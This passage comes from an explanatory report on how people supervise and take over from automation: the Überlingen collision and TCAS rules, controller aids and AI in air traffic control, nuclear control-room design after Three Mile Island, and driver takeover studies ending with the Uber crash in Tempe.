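| About 2 min 30 s | The Tupolev's crew is discussing an aircraft on its TCAS display | The missing visual warning would have appeared |
| 2 min 8 s | | A controller in Karlsruhe sees the conflict but cannot reach Zurich by telephone |
| 1 min 43 s | | Last moment for a normal descent to keep the required distance |
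| 50 s | TCAS warns both crews of traffic | |
| 43 s | | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 s | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | |
| 32 s | | An audible conflict alarm sounds once; nobody hears it |
| 29 s | Both aircraft are descending | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 s | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster | |
| 13 s | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent | The controller is occupied with the Airbus and misses the report |
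| 8 s | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster | |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

The BFU found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately, and that the controller's instruction, although late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not acted. Together, TCAS and the controller's instruction led both aircraft to descend.

TCAS did not send its commands to the ground, so the controller depended on a pilot to report them by radio. The Boeing's captain was flying alone while the co-pilot returned from the lavatory, and the controller's messages to the Tupolev were occupying the frequency. The report came 23 seconds after the command and overlapped with a call from the Airbus. The controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and could not have shown him the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision.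 He saw the Tupolev start down, believed he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

The Tupolev's crew had reason to trust the controller. His instruction to descend came seven seconds before the TCAS command and seemed to resolve a situation they had been watching for almost two minutes. A co-pilot with no duties on that flight twice pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The first time, the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction and told them the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

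The visual warning would have given the controller almost two more minutes. Even so, the BFU considered the backup radar good enough for safe control and named the single-controller night shift as one of the underlying causes. A second controller could have guided the Airbus. Other qualified staff were in the room to support the technical work, but nobody had told the controller what help they could offer.

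According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the agency replayed the collision in a simulator and found that its main radar system would have warned controllers in time, but its backup systems, like Zurich's, did not include the alert. A backup that lacks a protection the main system has should at least display a notice on the screen, and managers should add staff before anyone switches to it.

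### Whom pilots should obey

In 2002 the rules were unclear about what pilots should do when a controller and TCAS disagreed. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, let pilots use their best judgement. A clearer warning against manoeuvring opposite to TCAS instructions appeared in an annex of mostly technical specifications. The Tupolev's manual prohibited such manoeuvres, but it also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. The Boeing's operator had trained its pilots to follow TCAS.

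The same conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS commanded the 747 to climb, but its crew kept descending towards a DC-10 that was following its own TCAS command to descend. The aircraft avoided each other with last-moment manoeuvres, but nine people on the 747 were seriously injured.

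ICAO adopted clearer rules in March 2003, and they took effect that November. Pilots must follow a TCAS command immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports a TCAS command, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

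Giving TCAS priority makes sense because it coordinates both aircraft, while the controller speaks to one crew at a time and may be looking at an old radar position. TCAS resembles level 4 automation, since it recommends one manoeuvre and the pilot carries it out, but the 2003 rules leave the pilot almost no choice. The panel's ceiling still suits decisions that a person has time to review, but almost no time is left when TCAS recommends a manoeuvre.

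The rules also create a difficult handover for the controller, who must separate the aircraft until TCAS acts and then stop intervening. At Überlingen he could not know that TCAS had acted. The National Research Council panel had recommended in 1998 that controllers be able to display TCAS commands, and the BFU called for an automatic link after the collision. Such a link might have stopped the controller from repeating his instruction seven seconds after the TCAS commands. The BFU doubted that he could still have worked out a safe new instruction, so the display would mainly have helped by showing him when to stay silent.

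Engineers changed TCAS as well. The system at Überlingen was able to reverse its commands, but the two descending aircraft stayed too close in altitude to meet its conditions for a reversal. A version published in 2008 allowed reversals in more cases of this kind.

Clear rules did not completely solve the problem. A forum post by Squawk7777 (2013) reproduces Swiss investigators' findings on two aircraft that came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern in 2011. One crew followed TCAS at first, then went back to following the controller.

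Near an airport, TCAS also cannot make up for an overloaded controller in the last seconds before a collision, because it gives no climb or descent commands close to the ground, where they could cause a crash. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners at the time. The airliner's crew received a traffic warning but no command.

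### Finding conflicts earlier

Conflict-detection aids are meant to give controllers several minutes to act, so that TCAS never has to intervene. Brian Hilburn tested one in 1996 with experienced controllers in a simulation of Amsterdam airspace. The controllers worked without the aid, with conflict detection alone, or with detection and a recommended solution. Hilburn measured workload from eye movements, heart rate and the controllers' own ratings. Workload rose with traffic and fell with each added level of help.

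In two experiments published in 2005, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman had fully qualified controllers handle simulated traffic with and without an aid that pointed out conflicts in advance. The controllers performed better and had less work when the aid was reliable. But when it failed to point out a conflict, they were more likely to miss that conflict than when they worked without the aid. Eye-tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often when they had the aid.

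These results support giving controllers reliable aids, because the aids help every day and their failures may be rare. But the results also show that a controller is a weak backup for the task the aid performs. A designer who relies on controllers to catch the aid's misses should measure how often they do so with the aid running, because their performance without it will give too optimistic an estimate.

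In a 2009 study, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 conflict alerts from real traffic at American control centres and judged 45 per cent of them false. They found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or reacted to them more slowly, although people can learn to ignore false alarms. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. This suggests that they were still watching the traffic themselves and using the alert as a second check, which is harder when an aid takes over the search for conflicts.

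One way to keep controllers involved is to vary the amount of help. In a second study, Hilburn switched the aid's recommendations on and off as traffic rose and fell. Controllers had less workload than with a constant setting, especially in heavy traffic, and their monitoring tended to be better. Who controls the switching also seems to matter. In a separate flight simulation, people who turned automation on and off themselves performed better overall than people who got the same changes at the same times from what appeared to be an automatic system. That experiment did not involve air traffic control, but it supports letting controllers choose.

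The two controllers in a sector may need different things from the same aid. If the planner uses it to approve a more direct route that avoids every conflict, the radar controller has an aircraft on an unfamiliar path that they had no part in choosing. If the aid then fails, the radar controller must act within seconds. The National Research Council panel therefore wanted such tools introduced so that the whole team stayed aware of route changes. Computers can make it harder to keep the team aware, because colleagues notice a spoken instruction more easily than a few keystrokes.

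### Advice in the controller's own style

A controller may reject a machine's safe advice because it solves the problem in an unfamiliar way. There are usually several ways to keep two aircraft on crossing paths apart. One controller might turn the first aircraft behind the second, while another might turn the second or change an altitude. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn use the term "strategic conformance" for the match between a machine's approach and a person's own.

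They tested its effect with 16 professional controllers, who first solved simulated conflicts by themselves. The controllers later saw the same conflicts in disguised form, with advice that appeared to come from a computer. The advice was either a replay of the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, rated them higher and responded to them faster.

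The controllers still rejected some of their own solutions when these were presented as a computer's. They may have distrusted the computer, or they might not solve the same problem the same way twice. Either explanation would limit what personalised advice can achieve.

A high acceptance rate is also a poor measure of safety. Advice that copies a controller's habits may copy the bad ones, and a controller who recognises a familiar solution may check it less carefully. The researchers thought matched advice would be most useful when a tool is new and controllers are deciding whether to trust it. After that, a tool could be more valuable if it sometimes offers a better solution than the controller's own and shows why it is better.

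### AI in the control room

Much of the AI already in use supports the first of the panel's three scales. For example, Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht has used machine learning to predict the routes flights will actually take. A wrong prediction can mislead a controller but doesn't directly change an aircraft's course.

Other projects aim for more automation. The British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter began Project Bluebird in 2021, with the goal of live trials in which AI controls a section of airspace. They built a digital twin, a computer model of real airspace and traffic, where AI agents can practise without risk. Under the European regulator's scheme, an AI system that suggests a clearance would be at level 1, while one that sends it automatically under human oversight would be at level 2 and would exceed the panel's ceiling.

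Researchers can use a digital twin to test whether an AI agent keeps simulated aircraft apart in millions of situations. To find out whether a controller could take over after hours of watching the agent succeed, they also need to put real controllers in the simulation, let the agent fail without warning and time the recovery. They should do this at the traffic levels the agent makes possible, because a controller may be unable to handle that much traffic alone. Recovery should still not depend on skills that are likely to fade, as the panel recommended in 1998.

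Recent evidence suggests that controllers' fading skills are already a concern. In allAfrica in August 2026, Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, described her doctoral survey of controllers from South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, Britain, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. She found complacency, overreliance on automation and weaker manual skills. Automation failures also added to controllers' workload. Most respondents said that their systems did not work well together and that they used unofficial workarounds, which had led to incidents such as aircraft coming too close.

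Hendrikse doesn't give the number of respondents, so the survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. She also cites a 77 per cent rise in reported South African aviation incidents in 2021–2022, but this is weak evidence about automation because flying was recovering from the pandemic.

The controllers in Hendrikse's study said they did not trust AI to do their work, but none knew how their own operations already used it. Without that knowledge, controllers can't judge when to rely on a prediction or what they will lose if the system fails, much as the Zurich controller did not know that his visual warning was off. Regulators may also miss the problem, since Hendrikse found no explicit international standard requiring national authorities to certify automated air traffic control systems, and South Africa's authority reported a shortage of skilled technical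 inspectors.

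## Nuclear control-room crews who supervise a self-protecting plant

A reactor crew usually has more time to respond than a pilot or an air traffic controller, because the plant's automatic protection acts first. If the temperature, pressure or water level crosses a set limit, the protection system drops control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction. It also starts emergency cooling if the core needs it. Radioactive material in the fuel still produces heat at about 6 per cent of full power just after shutdown, so the core can overheat long after the reaction has stopped.

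An American control room usually has two reactor operators at the controls. A supervisor reads out the steps of a written procedure and tells the operators what to do. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, the supervisor's senior operator licence allows them both to work the controls and to direct other licensed operators. A shift technical adviser, who has an engineering background, stands back from the controls and checks whether the crew's explanation fits what the plant is doing. The adviser's post dates from the reforms that followed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. *Task I.A*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists these reforms.

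An operator must know whether each pump and valve has responded. The supervisor must know whether the procedure still suits the situation. The adviser needs an overall view of the plant that doesn't come from the crew, because a busy crew can keep believing a wrong explanation.

### The first thirty minutes

When a fault begins, dozens of alarms can sound before the crew knows what connects them. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, assumes that people are most likely to make mistakes at this point and that the risk falls as they get time to think. Regulators therefore expect the plant to keep itself safe for a while without operator action.

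| Body | Rule |
|---|---|
| ONR (Britain) | No human action should be necessary for about 30 minutes after the control room learns that a safety system is needed |
| Western European regulators' association | Operators should not have to start safety systems within 30 minutes of the fault itself |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Safety analyses may assume, for example, no action for 30 minutes in the control room or 60 minutes elsewhere in the plant |
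| NRC (United States) | No single figure; the NRC judges each case |

A made-up example shows how the British rule works. An alarm sounds at 3:00, and cooling must start by 3:50. The crew needs 20 minutes to work out what is wrong and 10 minutes to act. The designer still can't count on any action before 3:30, so must assume the crew finishes at 3:40, with 10 minutes to spare. If the diagnosis took 35 minutes, the crew would finish at 3:45, with 5 minutes to spare.

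ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes did not come from a study of how long operators take. It is a design rule that requires engineers to provide enough automatic protection, such as a large enough water tank. Designers in aviation mostly have to shorten the time people need, but reactor designers can also lengthen the time available.

The rule has exceptions. ONR accepts that a crane driver can react much sooner if they are already in control of a load and their response to any alarm is to stop. Owners of older plants can argue for early action by operators, but must show why automation isn't reasonably practicable. Actions outside the control room need a longer time allowance, because someone must first diagnose the fault, then pass on the instruction and travel to the equipment.

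The NRC considered a time rule for more than twenty years. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, its staff assumed in 1982 that automatic safety controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators would fail about once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. The staff called the uncertainties in their analysis very large, but these assumptions show why automation looked attractive for the first few minutes.

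In 1995 NRC staff proposed adopting an industry standard for response times. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, objected because it couldn't review the standard's technical basis, according to its *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The NRC closed the matter in 2000 without a new requirement, on the grounds that training, simulators and emergency procedures had improved enough.

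Judging each case separately depends heavily on the evidence for each one. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a weak case at the Salem plant in New Jersey. After a leak, the plant's emergency pumps draw water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs low, operators must switch the pumps to water that has already passed through the reactor. The switch took more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the owner changed the procedure, leaving the crew 11.3 minutes after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could manage this if a particular valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, and the owner's analysis had left out plausible operator errors.

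### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

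A lamp on the control panel went out when the system commanded the valve to close, but no instrument showed the valve's actual position. The operators saw the lamp was off and concluded that the valve had closed. The pipe beyond it was unusually hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so a high temperature seemed normal. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were behind the main panel.

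About two minutes after the accident began, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor, which was the right response. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank partly full of steam that keeps the system at the right pressure. Because the open valve was at the top of this tank, the water level there rose while the reactor was losing water. Their training had stressed that they must not let the pressuriser fill completely, since they could then lose control of the pressure. Less than five minutes into the accident, they shut off one emergency pump and cut back the remaining flow.

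About half the core eventually melted. The crew stopped the leak after 2 hours and 22 minutes by closing a backup valve, as a supervisor who had just arrived suggested. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have remained relatively minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

Another crew had made the same mistake in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. This did little harm because they found the open valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor had been running at low power. Engineers at the manufacturer recommended clearer instructions, but these had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident. Two crews had drawn the same wrong conclusion from similar instruments and training, so individual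 carelessness is a poor explanation.

The lesson for displays is to measure what operators need to know. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, part of a new American rule for reactors, requires direct indication of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed. The display must also show automatically when someone has bypassed a safety system. But a valve sensor alone might not have saved the core, because the operators also misread the water level. They needed a display that showed how close the water in the reactor was to boiling.

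Emergency procedures changed for the same reason. Older ones often required a crew to identify the accident before choosing what to do. Newer ones are based on symptoms, so a crew that sees that cooling is too low can restore it before finding the leak. This gives reactor crews the kind of safe first step that the pilots of Air France 447 needed.

### When people may overrule protection

The operators at Three Mile Island had the authority to reduce emergency cooling and did so when the reactor needed it. ONR's guide would rule this out for the first 30 minutes, when a mistake is most likely. During that period, operators should not be able to switch off or weaken a working safety system while a protection signal still calls for it. They should still be able to start protection early and to step in if the safety system fails.

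Permanently banning operators from stopping the emergency pumps would also be dangerous, because in some accidents pumps that run for too long force more radioactive water out through the leak. After Three Mile Island, the NRC told operators to keep the pumps running until specific conditions were met, including that the reactor water was well below its boiling point. Crews could still stop the pumps, but they now had to base that decision on a measurement of whether the core was safe.

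This restriction is easier to justify than the similar hard limits on an Airbus. A false signal in a reactor usually shuts it down or adds cooling water, which is expensive and can cause other problems but seldom creates an immediate danger, whereas a false signal on an aircraft can push the nose down when the pilots need to climb.

Emergencies can also go beyond what the licence anticipated. American rules let a plant depart from its licence conditions when the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action is obviously adequate. In plants under the new rule, a senior operator or an operator with the new general licence must approve the departure, according to the eCFR. This puts the decision with someone on shift who knows the state of the plant and makes clear who is responsible.

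### How American regulators review the division of work

An American company that wants to build a reactor must show the NRC how it has divided the work between people and machines. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by NRC staff. Designers list the functions that keep the plant safe, such as stopping the chain reaction and removing heat. For each function they ask whether full automation is mandatory, perhaps because people would be too slow, and whether it is achievable. Full automation is rarely both, so people and machines share most of the work. Designers then test the division, for example with crews in a simulator, and revise it.

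The two questions improve on Fitts's list because they begin with what safety requires. They also let designers identify functions that must be automated but that nobody can automate. No division of tasks will solve that problem, so the engineers have to change the plant.

Dickerson and colleagues illustrate the result with a burst steam-generator tube, which lets radioactive water from the reactor leak into the clean water that makes steam for the turbine.

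| Function | Who or what performs it | What the crew needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the chain reaction | The protection system, with an operator as backup | Whether the reactor has shut down |
| Isolate the damaged steam generator | Operators, following a procedure | Which generator is leaking and which valves have closed |
| Send water to the intact generators | Operators, using powered pumps | Whether the water is arriving |
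| Carry heat away from the fuel | Natural circulation, as hot water rises and cooler water sinks | Whether the water is still circulating |

Automation could take over the valve work in the second row, freeing the operators for harder decisions. But the crew would lose practice at a job it might have to do by hand, and the supervisor would need to know which steps the machine had finished. Jamieson and Skraaning faced related problems when they helped develop plans for highly automated reactors. They had to decide whether a crew should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one operator should communicate with it or the whole crew should follow the exchange. They found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation.

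The NRC staff wanted to know whether methods for dividing work between people and machines had improved since the agency published its main guidance in 1983. They screened 8,729 publications and kept 123. About 39 per cent of these described ways of dividing work without measuring anything, and 24 per cent used quantitative methods, which were not significantly newer. Dickerson and colleagues think the quantitative methods may suit new reactors better, because a model of the plant can include natural processes as well as people and machines.

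Most of the publications recommended moderate automation, which the review identifies as levels 5 and 6 on the ten-step scale. For control rooms, the two levels need separate tests because level 6 sets a deadline for a veto, which a crew facing dozens of alarms could easily miss.

The 111 publications that discussed keeping people involved also favoured adjusting the division of work as conditions change, as Hilburn did with the air traffic controllers' aid. But the review cites an earlier evaluation, which found that the NRC's guidance doesn't adequately cover what should trigger such changes or how operators' roles should shift. Agreement in the literature is therefore a poor reason to let a plant's automation reassign tasks during an emergency, when a crew that has just lost track of the plant's condition could also become confused about who is doing what.

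### Letting physics do the work

Designers can also rely on physics for a safety function. Some protection is inherent in the reactor's materials. In large water-cooled reactors, for example, the chain reaction slows as the temperature rises. Other protection is passive, meaning that it uses equipment driven by gravity, pressure differences or natural circulation instead of powered pumps. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor relies heavily on passive cooling. Under NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, the goal is for passive systems to work for 72 hours without operators or outside help. That gives the crew three days, compared with half an hour in older plants.

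People can still defeat passive protection. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a maintenance worker who leaves a valve closed and blocks natural circulation. Closed valves similarly kept backup water from the steam generators for the first eight minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. Passive safety therefore moves some of the human risk from the control room to maintenance, where a mistake can go unnoticed for months.

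Crews also need to see whether a passive system is working. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the operators of Unit 1 closed valves on a largely passive cooling system to keep the reactor from cooling too fast. The tsunami then cut the power, including to the indicator lights. Managers assumed for hours that the system was still cooling the reactor.

The NRC has now written this wider choice into its rules. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported in March that the agency had finished 10 CFR Part 53, its new licensing framework for advanced reactors. The framework is optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Power Magazine reported that in July the NRC proposed a package of amendments to Part 53 and other reactor rules.

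Under Part 53, an applicant must assign each safety function to human action, automation, active equipment, passive equipment, inherent characteristics or some combination of these. eCFR's *Design requirements* also requires the applicant to use the analysis behind these assignments in designing the plant, rather than giving operators whatever functions are left once the design is finished.

The rule has a category, self-reliant-mitigation facilities, for plants that don't rely on people in an accident. Under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, such a plant must meet its safety criteria without counting on human action, and no credible human error may disable the features it depends on. The second condition matters most in light of Three Mile Island, where the automatic cooling worked until operators turned it down.

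Even these plants must have licensed operators who monitor them continuously and can shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working. The shift must also have access to engineering expertise for situations that the procedures and training don't cover, although NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* allows alternatives to a dedicated technical adviser. These operators may struggle to stay alert, but the best reason to accept the arrangement is that the plant's safety case doesn't depend on their vigilance.

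### Does more automation make failures worse?

In plants that do depend on their crews, designers need to know how extra automation affects people's ability to handle its failures. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. As automation did more, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people became less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Both problems were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

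Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the result applied to expert crews. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and only two of those four tested professionals on their own kind of work. They compared these four with their own experiment, in which licensed reactor operators handled complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator with four levels of procedure automation.

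The scores below are rank correlations. A score of 1 means the measure always rose as automation increased, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship. A dash means there was no score.

| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after automation failed | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their speciality | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Military personnel on a futuristic task | 0 | – | 0 |
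| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – |
| Licensed reactor operators | 0 | – | 1 |

The reactor operators' awareness improved with more automation, contrary to the prediction from the meta-analysis. The level of automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in awareness that other factors in the experiment didn't explain, which is a large effect. The operators' workload and routine performance did not change consistently.

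The table is strong evidence against assuming that automation always makes experts less aware. It provides very little evidence about failures, because only the air traffic controllers have a score for them. That score, a zero, is doubtful because it comes from Metzger and Parasuraman's experiments, in which controllers did worse when their aid missed a conflict than when they had no aid. The scoring method also reduces each experiment to a simple ranking, and Jamieson and Skraaning themselves had doubts about the method.

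Jamieson and Skraaning published their full study in 2020, with a title announcing the absence of the trade-off in complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by again questioning whether predictions from simpler tasks apply to complex workplaces. Both sides have a point. An experiment in which automation doesn't improve routine performance can't show what people lose in exchange for that improvement. But designers also can't safely apply results from students with a few hours' training to licensed crews.

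Several differences could explain the conflicting results. Licensed operators understand the plant well enough to notice when an automated step doesn't make sense, and they work in a crew whose members check one another. They also know from a written procedure what the automation should do next, so automating the procedure may free them to keep track of the plant. A student watching an unfamiliar system alone has none of these advantages. The harm may also exist among experts but appear only when the automation fails in a way the procedure doesn't cover.

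Researchers could test this by having licensed crews work with each level of automation long enough to rely on it, then making the automation carry out a wrong step without an alarm. They would need to measure how long each crew takes to notice and recover, and test enough crews to detect a moderate difference. Until then, designers have good reason to automate procedures in ways that help a crew follow what the plant is doing, but they lack good evidence that the crew will catch the automation's mistakes.

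## Car drivers who monitor automation or take over from it

A car driver may have to take back control as suddenly as an airline pilot, but with much less preparation. Airlines select their pilots, train them in simulators and put two of them in the cockpit. Carmakers sell automation to anyone with a licence, whether or not the buyer reads the manual, and most drivers have no second crew member to catch their mistakes. Drivers also have less time. The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes between when the autopilot disconnected and the crash. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres every second and may be only two seconds behind the next vehicle.

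Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, note that aviation has put more resources into protocols and training for transferring control. They add that a car's automation can reach its limits abruptly, such as when lane markings disappear. Drivers therefore need to follow the traffic and know what the car is doing for them, what it can't handle and whether it will warn them.

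### Three jobs in the same seat

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels by how much of the whole driving task the car performs. The levels therefore don't match the ten-step scale for choosing an action.

| SAE level | What the car does | Job of the person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes briefly, as in emergency braking | Drives |
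| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Drives, with help |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Stands by to take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Rides as a passenger in those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Rides as a passenger |

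Some level 2 cars let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but drivers must still watch the road and intervene without being prompted. Britain approved one such system, Ford's BlueCruise, for motorways in 2023. At level 3 the driver may do something else, such as watch a film, but must stay awake and respond to a takeover alert. At level 4 the person could sleep, or the driver's seat may be empty while staff assist a fleet of cars remotely.

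The three jobs are easy to confuse because in all of them the person may be sitting behind a wheel that turns by itself. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) uses a simpler division, partly because the public is confused about what current cars can do. It separates assisted driving, where the driver is responsible the whole time, from unsupervised automation, where the car is responsible for certain periods. The most dangerous confusion is to treat a level 2 car like a level 3 car and wait for a takeover request that may never come.

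### The Volvo experiment

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Volvo researchers Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether clear instructions and frequent reminders would keep supervising drivers ready to act. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of these, 76 drivers met an obstacle that the car did nothing to avoid. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed these drivers' reactions in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

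The researchers simulated the automation, with a safety driver in the back seat. Sixteen participants read instructions, and the other 60 had classroom training. All learned that they had to supervise the car as they would in normal driving, and that it could not handle some situations, such as objects in the lane. They knew they could steer or brake at any time. A warning appeared on the dashboard if they looked away for too long or too often. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder after five seconds without contact.

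For half an hour, the test car followed another vehicle without trouble at up to 70 km/h. Then either a garbage bag or an inflatable replica of a stationary car appeared in its path. Drivers could first see the object from a crest about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the vehicle ahead then hid it until swerving about three seconds before impact. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

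Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the object. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds.

| Group | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, as the designers intended, but did not make drivers understand that they had to act. Almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the object, although they had been told otherwise. The typical driver with classroom training showed surprise more than seven seconds before reaching the object but began to steer only about a second and a half before. Nearly half of those who crashed never steered.

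The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers. They also knew they were in a study, and the track had no other traffic. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on instructions. The drivers may have learned more about the car from half an hour of faultless driving than from the classroom.

The simulator experiment in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* had a similar result. Drivers using hands-off level 2 automation responded to hazards later than when they drove manually, and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed.

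### How long a takeover takes

A driver on standby may look away, so the car has to request a takeover early enough for the driver to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the research, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. The time budget runs from the request until the automation disengages.

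In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeover time and found an average of a little under three seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet, doing something that needed their eyes, or facing a less urgent situation. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds when there was no emergency.

A driver's first input when taking over shows little about whether they understand the traffic. *Highly automated driving*, for example, gave drivers eight seconds to take over by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button. A driver could push the button in time without having noticed a lorry alongside.

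*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separates immediate reactions, such as looking up, from slower, conscious responses, such as taking over. Drivers with better situation awareness had faster immediate reactions. But takeover time depended mainly on drivers' spare mental capacity, and situation awareness explained little of the remaining variation. An absorbing task can therefore delay a takeover even if the driver knows roughly what is on the road.

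Drivers' control of the car can remain poor long after they take over. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. Judged only by takeover time, many of those drivers would have counted as successful within the first few seconds.

Drivers can still take over well when the car asks them early. In a second test-track experiment, Pipkorn studied drivers who did not have to supervise the car, which asked them to take over shortly before a hazard came into view. All of them took over without a collision, and they drove about as well as they had after manual driving. The automated periods lasted less than 15 minutes, so the result may not hold after several hours of automation.

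Comparing this with the Volvo result suggests that standing by can be safer than supervising, even though drivers on standby pay less attention. The request alerts them that they need to step in, which the supervising drivers had failed to realise. But the two experiments used different events, so they don't show how much of the difference the request caused.

Standing by is safer only if the car can detect its own limits. In a simulator study that Merat and Louw describe, the automation failed without warning, and drivers who had been doing another task took longer to regain control and left their lane more often than drivers who had been watching the road. International rules for level 3 cars also cover drivers who don't respond to a request to take over. The draft Pipkorn describes, now UN Regulation 157, requires the car to begin a manoeuvre that minimises the risk, such as stopping,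 but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Ten seconds is enough for most first responses, but much less than the half-minute or more that drivers needed to steer steadily.

Takeover times from such experiments are a poor guide to supervision at level 2. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that drivers in real traffic often intervene without a takeover request, so there is no request from which to measure their response time. The researchers instead timed the driver's first action relative to the moment the automation disengaged. This measure shows how a driver took control, but not how long a hazard had been visible before the driver understood it.

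### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with experimental software meant to do all the driving on mapped routes. The test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, still had to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies the car as level 3. Vasquez's job was closer to that of a level 2 driver, because she had to supervise constantly and could not count on a request to take over.

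The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and places her outside the car's path | |
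| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
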